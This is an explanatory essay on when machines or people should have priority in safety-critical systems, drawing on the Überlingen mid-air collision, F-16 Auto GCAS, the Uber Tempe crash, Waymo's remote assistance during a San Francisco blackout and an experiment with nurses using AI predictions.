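TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and the time the reply takes to arrive gives its distance. The computer extends both flight paths in straight lines to predict how close the aircraft will come and how soon. If they will come too close, it first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to change the rate of climb or descent, such as to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

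To choose a direction, the computer simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after five seconds to allow for the pilot's reaction time. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap when the aircraft are closest, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. The two aircraft exchange their choices over a data link, so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

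Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 25 seconds from colliding. If both crews react after five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, each moves 500 feet in the remaining time. Ignoring the moment it takes to build up speed, the possible results are:

| First crew, told to climb | Second crew, told to descend | Vertical gap as they pass |
|---|---|---|
| climbs | descends | 1,000 feet |
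| climbs | stays level | 500 feet |
| climbs | climbs | none |
| descends | climbs | 1,000 feet |

In the last row both crews disobey and are as safe as if both had obeyed. From equal heights it doesn't matter who climbs, so the machine needs no better judgement than a pilot's to be useful. It only has to give the two crews matching instructions, which neither pilot can do alone. (If the aircraft start at different heights, two disobedient crews may cross through each other's altitude, which is much worse.)

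### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany at night, on crossing paths. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructed what happened in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft, but only one was working. For years, their employer had tolerated the second night controller leaving to rest when traffic was light. The remaining controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were converging.

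Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard the traffic advisory. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. His message lasted almost eight seconds, and before it ended the instructor in command of the Tupolev had asked the pilot at the controls to descend. The pilot pushed the control column forward in the same second that TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb. TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend, and its captain started down about two seconds later.

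The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot sitting behind the commander, with no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot pulled back on the column, and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper. Then the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. The instructor acknowledged it at once, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The controller also said the other traffic was ahead and to the right, although the Boeing was coming from the left.

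With both aircraft descending, TCAS issued stronger commands to each crew. The Boeing received "increase descent", and the Tupolev received "increase climb" eight seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's copilot again called out the command to climb. The Boeing's crew had told Zurich about their TCAS descent only five seconds before the "increase climb" command. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

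Either instruction could have separated the two aircraft. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original altitude by the end, so it would have passed well beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing's descent would have worked. The Boeing crew followed TCAS exactly and died because the Tupolev crew followed the controller instead. On the Lion Air flight from Bali, a spare pilot's observation had helped save the aircraft. The Tupolev's spare pilot was also right, but his colleagues had already chosen whom to believe.

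The Tupolev's pilots had some reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS. Their operations manual treated lookout and the controller's instructions as the main protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) down to the operators, were incomplete and "partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's text differently because it was ambiguous. American pilots already gave TCAS priority over the controller, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* from the training site Code7700.

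The danger was also known. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, was preparing a safety bulletin that month whose first example was a controller's instruction that contradicted a TCAS command. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) appeared after the collision and included condolences to those affected.

### New rules and a change of command

ICAO has since given TCAS priority. Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. ICAO's procedures make an exception for a manoeuvre that would itself endanger the aircraft, such as a climb that would end in a stall.

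The rule does not help a crew when the other crew disobeys, and the software of 2002 handled that case badly. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that the earlier version would not reverse its commands while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, which could happen when one crew disobeyed and both aircraft moved the same way. EUROCONTROL lists the flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. The correction was proposed in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped test it. Version 7.1 can detect that the other aircraft is not complying and reverse the obedient crew's command, in this case from "descend" to "climb, climb now", so safety depends less on both crews obeying.

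Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old wording did not make clear that pilots had to reduce their rate of climb or descent. Pilots had responded wrongly to it as many as 23 times a year, by EUROCONTROL's count.

### How often pilots obey

Pilots still often fail to follow the commands. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours in European airspace and classified only 38% of resolution advisories as followed. In another 58%, crews either did not follow the command or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Compliance improved markedly by 12 seconds after the command, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.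 The full report, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), is the most recent large assessment of this kind.

Mid-air collisions are rare despite these figures. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transport at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundredfold improvement since 1970. Other layers of protection keep most aircraft apart, and many advisories are needless, especially near busy airports where pilots are keeping clear of each other by sight. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL acknowledged its study could not establish directly whether disobeying advisories made flying less safe, though in a number of cases disobeying them left much less vertical space between the aircraft.

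Needless commands tempt pilots to use their own judgement. The earlier formula shows why the risk of doing so outweighs the benefit here, if a needless command counts as a machine error. Suppose that 99% of commands are needless, and that pilots recognise all of those but also wrongly reject 5% of the necessary ones. Overriding then reduces expected harm only if ignoring a necessary command is less than about 2,000 times as harmful as an unneeded climb or descent. A detour of a few hundred feet does very little harm, while a collision can kill everyone on two aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft isn't enough to make a pilot's judgement safe either, since the Tupolev's commander had reported the Boeing in sight almost a minute before they collided.

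Nobody knows how much of the disobedience is deliberate, because the radar study did not examine reasons. Lack of practice probably accounts for some of it. A pilot survey summarised in *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covers crossing manoeuvres, in which one aircraft passes through the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots in experiments at Georgia Tech complied fully in 68% of runs and that a training programme was effective.

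Another remedy is to let the autopilot fly the command. Airbus developed such a function, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* argues for it on the ground that pilots often do not respond as the TCAS calculations require. Those calculations assume a five-second pilot reaction time, just as Boeing assumed three seconds for MCAS. But automation may not help in every encounter. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, an automatic response made full compliance more common overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs.

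### Auto GCAS: taking the controls at the last moment

Many F-16 fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the escape manoeuvre itself. It entered service in 2014 to prevent undamaged aircraft from crashing into the ground, which can happen when a pilot passes out in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or focuses on a target for too long. According to the manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

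*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

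The computer combines GPS position, a stored terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance. It predicts the flight path and compares it with the height of the ground plus a safety buffer, according to *GCAS Details*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation for an open version of such a system. The computer also has to allow for the height the aircraft will lose during the recovery, so the last moment to act is when a recovery would still clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop.

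Basic mechanics gives a rough estimate of when that is. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ loses roughly v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g) of height while it pulls out at n times the force of gravity. At 400 knots and 45 degrees, with the 5 g pull that Auto GCAS uses, it loses about 1,000 feet. It loses almost another 500 feet for each second it spends rolling upright and building up the pull. If that takes two seconds, the system would have to act about 2,000 feet above the terrain, plus the buffer.

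Acting earlier would leave more margin, but F-16 pilots dive towards the ground and fly close to it on purpose. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's main purpose third. In the dive above, five more seconds of warning would make the system trigger more than 2,000 feet higher and interrupt a lot of normal flying. Pilots might then switch it off, as lorry drivers do with a brake assistant that reacts to merging cars. Waiting also makes a conflict with the pilot's intentions unlikely, since an alert pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already.

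Hobbs and colleagues note that the pilot can still cancel the manoeuvre or switch the system off. Host reported in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35's system first prompts the pilot, takes over only if there is no response, and then hands control back. A conscious pilot therefore keeps the final say, but the machine has priority by default, which protects a pilot who is unconscious.

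The highest official count comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's page is undated, so the difference may be one later rescue. Both organisations have an interest in a high number, but when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Judging the system as a whole would also require a count of needless activations, which these figures do not include.

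### When does machine priority make sense?

Both systems deal with a narrow hazard that engineers can define as a distance from another aircraft or the ground. They measure that distance reliably and do not intervene when the data are poor. TCAS issues no resolution advisory if the other aircraft's track is highly uncertain, and the open ground-avoidance design blocks the manoeuvre if the attitude sensor fails. (MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, would not meet this condition.) The hazard leaves no time to deliberate, and a known manoeuvre, either a modest climb or descent or a pull-up, is nearly always safe even when unnecessary.

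A small extension of the task can break one of these conditions. A system related to Auto GCAS is designed to prevent fighters from hitting each other as well as the ground. AFRL reported in 2021 that the software had passed its flight tests four years earlier but could not enter service, because no suitable data link existed to tell each aircraft where the others were. Unlike terrain, other aircraft move, so a stored map cannot supply their positions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) extends the idea to several aircraft at once and to fixed obstacles such as no-fly zones. In those conditions, a pull-up that clears a ridge may lead into another aircraft's path, so designers can no longer rely on one manoeuvre being safe.

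Flying a whole mission is a much less bounded task than avoiding a collision. The US Air Force is testing AI software that flies six modified F-16s, and the pilot can override it, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that pilots stood by to take over when AI software practised evading simulated missiles in another modified F-16. Evading a missile leaves as little time as avoiding a hillside, but the right manoeuvre depends on what the missile does, and the software is still being tested.

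Time pressure alone is therefore a weak argument for giving the machine priority. Santoro's soldiers looking for a white van have only seconds to decide, but they are not sure what they are seeing, and people may die whether they fire or hold fire. A system that made the decision for them would have no safe default either.

Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as one example of a general design in which a simple, checkable monitor watches a complicated controller and steps in only when a safety limit is at risk. Auto GCAS itself uses no machine learning, but in the general design the controller can be an AI system as well as a pilot, and the monitor can overrule either. Engineers can verify the monitor without fully verifying the controller.

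The monitor can enforce only what engineers can specify and sensors can measure. "Stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft" is an inequality that a computer can check many times a second. No similar inequality expresses "Do not fire on civilians", because someone first has to decide who is a civilian.

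## Self-driving cars: back-up drivers and remote staff

Auto GCAS can take priority over a pilot partly because the ground is easy to identify. The software in a self-driving car has to identify whatever enters the road, and companies testing such software have relied on a person in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The back-up driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering, but she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

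### What the software detected

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling at 44 mph at night, on a road with street lights, when its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

The software assigned each object a category and used it to predict where the object would go. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the category changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object with no record of movement.

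| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
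| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software rechecked the hazard or the driver took over. The car gave Vasquez no audible warning when this delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

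Removing only the one-second delay, which has drawn much of the attention, would have slowed the car but not prevented the crash. By simple mechanics, braking at the system's full limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to less than 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and at that rate the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph. Either the software or the driver had to react earlier to avoid hitting her.

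The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash. Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The factory braking was close to the simple monitor that Hobbs and colleagues recommend placing over a complicated controller, but Uber relied on Vasquez to do that monitoring.

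### The driver and the company

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

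Vasquez's inattention was also predictable. According to the NTSB, researchers have found that people who monitor automation in many industries have the weakness Bainbridge described. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she had been on public roads for 39 minutes, which is past Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had made the logging easier, but using it meant looking away from the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

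Uber also had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Most checks followed a report of a possible violation, so other drivers probably broke the ban without being caught. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber relied on a human response it had not measured, although it could have used the recordings to test it.

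Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians in the middle of the road, and the company used motorised dummies to train them to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. However, it had not prepared its software to predict such crossings.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

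### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. People hold the operator responsible for something she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including Air France 447 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The press blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading elsewhere. Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called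 the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

Within days of the fatal crash in Tempe, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the back-up driver might face charges. A year later, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

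At the sentencing hearing described in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer answered that once Uber sent her out alone, a crash was only a matter of time. The defence also said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, the company's own messages had distracted her. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted this.

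Elish's concept fits the case only in part. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, working brakes and an explicit rule against using her phone, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it was reasonable to expect her to respond instantly. She would have had to do so only if she had waited for the car's alert instead of watching the road. It is less reasonable to expect anyone to stay attentive through shift after shift of watching a car drive itself. The people who removed the second operator, left the cameras' recordings unwatched and switched off the emergency braking had far more control over that risk, and none of them faced charges.

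### Watching the road without intervening

The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds assumes that an attentive driver would have recognised the need to act. Researchers at Volvo Cars and their colleagues tested that assumption with ordinary drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten et al., 2018). In three test-track experiments, 106 people had to supervise a car with highly reliable automation. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not react.

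In the main comparison, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders to supervise had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their responsibility to intervene. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

This weakens the case for relying on attention monitors like the one Uber installed after the crash. A camera can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they expect to have to brake. The problem may have been worse in Tempe, because Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Vasquez might therefore have hesitated even if she had been watching the road. But her training had warned her about pedestrians, and the people in the Volvo experiments had less practice with such hazards. The 28% figure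 shows that watching the road is not enough, but it can't be applied directly to trained test drivers.

Most takeover experiments examine an easier task, in which the car signals the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been using a handheld device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

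That average depends heavily on how urgent the researchers made the situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. Their takeover times, with and without a secondary task, ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. People can react faster when they have to. In a simulator experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), *"Take over!"*, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but generally handled the situation worse.

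Touching the controls is also only the start of taking over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their steering. An experiment that measures only the time until a driver first touches the wheel can therefore greatly underestimate how long a takeover takes.

### Ten seconds to respond

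Some cars on sale let the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions, as long as the driver takes over when the car signals. Engineers call this conditional automation, or Level 3. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers such systems on motorways and similar roads, the car must start a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, normally after waiting at least ten seconds.

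Ten seconds is more than three times the average in Zhang and colleagues' review. It would have been too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, and is much shorter than the time Merat and colleagues' drivers took to steer steadily. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Many hazards come into view much closer than that, so the regulation requires the car itself to brake or steer when a collision is imminent. If the driver fails to respond, the car should stop, but it may still be in a motorway lane.

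This is a much better arrangement than Uber's, because the machine remains responsible for the seconds in which a person can't help. But the driver could still be wrongly blamed. Elish observes that under certification rules, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over in an emergency. The same reasoning could apply to a driver who takes the wheel after nine seconds and swerves into another car. The car would have met its time limit, so the driver would be the only obvious person to blame.

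### Remote staff who advise the car

According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme concluded that it couldn't reasonably solve this handover problem and gave up on having a person take over in difficult situations. The programme became Waymo, which now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When one of its cars meets a confusing situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the scene and answers or suggests a plan. The car's software still handles braking, steering and collision avoidance.

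The remote worker has much less control over the car than Vasquez had. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that its staff had never remotely driven its cars on public roads (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. Tesla uses remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to techyes (2026).

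Delay is one reason to keep these speeds low. Waymo puts the delay between car and worker at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, in a letter quoted by techyes (2026). In 250 milliseconds, before the worker has begun to react, a car travels about five metres at 45 mph and about 20 centimetres at 2 mph. The delay hardly matters if the worker is only answering a question about a stopped car, as long as someone is free to answer.

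Limiting remote staff to advice also gives the car's software the final say. Every company that Senator Markey's office (2026) asked claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. If so, a bad answer from a tired worker should not cause a crash. But the office reports that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. The software can reject bad advice only if it detects the danger, and it may have requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene.

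Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, questioned seven companies, including Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. In a separate investigation report (2026), his office argued that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when there is no back-up driver in the car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he asked federal safety officials to investigate and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency". He complained, among other things, that they refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that information, outsiders cannot calculate the number of requests per car.

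Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one worker for about every 43 cars, and 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. The workers can't watch every car continuously, and Waymo doesn't claim that they do. The arrangement works if most cars need no help and the others need it at different times.

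### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many self-driving cars needing help at once. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that crossing was safe. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

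A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm remote staff. Suppose that each request takes a worker 30 seconds. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, they keep about 25 of 70 workers busy, and hardly any car has to wait. But suppose a blackout makes 1,000 cars each ask after every three minutes of driving. Even if all 70 workers help only those cars, they can answer 140 requests a minute, while the cars would make about 286 if none had to wait. The queue grows until each car waits more than three and a half minutes for every answer, and more than half of the cars are stopped at any moment.

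These request rates are illustrative, since Waymo hasn't published its own. The result also depends on how long each answer takes. If workers needed only ten seconds per request, the same 70 people could keep up. But a blackout is likely to make requests harder as well as more frequent, because police officers are directing traffic and other drivers are behaving unpredictably. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a post from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

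Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile networks. If an emergency cuts a car's connection to remote workers, they can't override it when they need to, and hiring more of them would not help. Axios warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could seriously obstruct roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.

Stopping is usually safe when one car is confused, but during the blackout it protected most passengers while putting other people at risk. Officials at a later city hearing heard that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electricity company fire that had caused the outage. The surge in requests had also slowed Waymo's answers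 on its hotline for emergency crews, so people beside a stopped car could have trouble reaching someone with the authority to move it.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. Each car did roughly what its designers intended when it stopped and asked for help. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need for rules on how robotaxi companies use remote staff. Regulators could easily set a minimum number of workers per car, but that would show little about how well a company would handle a blackout unless they also tested how long cars wait when a whole city's fleet asks for help.

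Waymo's first remedy was to reduce its cars' need for help. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the company would update its cars to handle power cuts better. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but would also remove a human check at junctions where the software is unsure. The effect on safety depends on how often remote workers had been correcting the cars rather than confirming what the software already planned to do, which Waymo could work out from its records. San Francisco officials also wanted the company to rely less on firefighters and police officers to move its disabled cars, a job that remote workers can't do when the connection is down.

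## Clinicians and AI predictions: what experiments show

Outsiders can't tell how often Waymo's remote staff correct its cars and how often they only confirm a plan. In medicine, researchers have tested how people use a machine's advice by showing clinicians past cases with and without an AI prediction, then comparing the clinicians' judgements with what happened to the patients.

In one of the most useful experiments, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University, who had co-written the critique of "strong" and "silent" automation, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. In 2025 they published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* and explained them to general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an article in AI Frontiers.

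### The Ohio State experiment

Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. Participants rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

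The researchers compared four versions of the screen:

- patient data with no AI help
- the data plus an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the data plus AI annotations that highlighted the readings relevant to the patient's condition
- the data plus both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's press release, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), rounds these figures to a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

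A loss of more than 100% is possible because the percentages measure how much AI changed the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and other cases. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of four points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss means both groups get the same average rating. With a 120% loss, the nurse rates emergencies 0.8 points lower on average than other patients.

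The AI did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When working with the AI, the nurses could have overridden it on those cases, but they followed it and rated emergencies as routine. These missed overrides fit Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias, because the contrary evidence was on the same screen.

Adding explanatory annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said in the release that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction helped less when the AI was right and harmed less when it was wrong. A hospital that is most concerned about the worst cases might reasonably prefer annotations alone.

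Further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers found no sign that participants had stopped trying or knowingly left the decision to the AI. If that is correct, reminding staff that they are responsible for the final decision will do little. Reminders similarly failed to stop some drivers in the Volvo experiments from hitting an obstacle they were looking at.

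Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated past cases on a screen instead of treating patients. A nurse at the bedside can look at the patient, ask a colleague or repeat a measurement. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show how well experienced staff would resist a bad prediction.

### Why an average can hide the worst cases

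Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method Joint Activity Testing. Testers measure how well people perform with the machine on cases chosen so that the machine does well on some, poorly on others and very badly on a few. They report the results separately for each level of machine performance.

An average can look good even when some results are disastrous. Suppose an AI is very accurate in 90% of cases and badly misleading in the other 10%. Taking the middle of each range from the experiment, nurses would do 60% better in the first group and 108% worse in the second, for an average improvement of 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the system, without knowing that its nurses would rank patients in roughly the wrong order in one case out of ten. The average would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were badly misleading.

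The average also gives the same weight to a point of too much concern about a stable patient as to a point of too little concern about a dying one. A hospital should weight these errors by the harm they do, as in the earlier comparison. It also needs to know how often each kind of case arises on its own wards. Joint Activity Testing cannot show this, because the testers deliberately include many cases in which the machine fails.

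Asking staff whether the AI helps them is a poor substitute for testing. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Morey and his colleagues have used their method in several fields since 2020, mostly with 20 to 30 participants at a time. Every system had done well on its own, but every test of people using one revealed serious weaknesses. This is not very surprising, because a test that includes the machine's worst failures is likely to find some cases in which people make mistakes by following it. The size of the drop in performance is more informative, because it shows how much protection a human override adds. The researchers acknowledge that such tests need expertise and are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

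They advise against relying on patches for each failure a test reveals, and prefer systems that help people notice unexpected failures and recover from them. One of their draft principles is that a machine should show people where its model of the world is wrong, even if it cannot detect the error itself. The annotations seem to have been a step in that direction, but the red bar had more influence.

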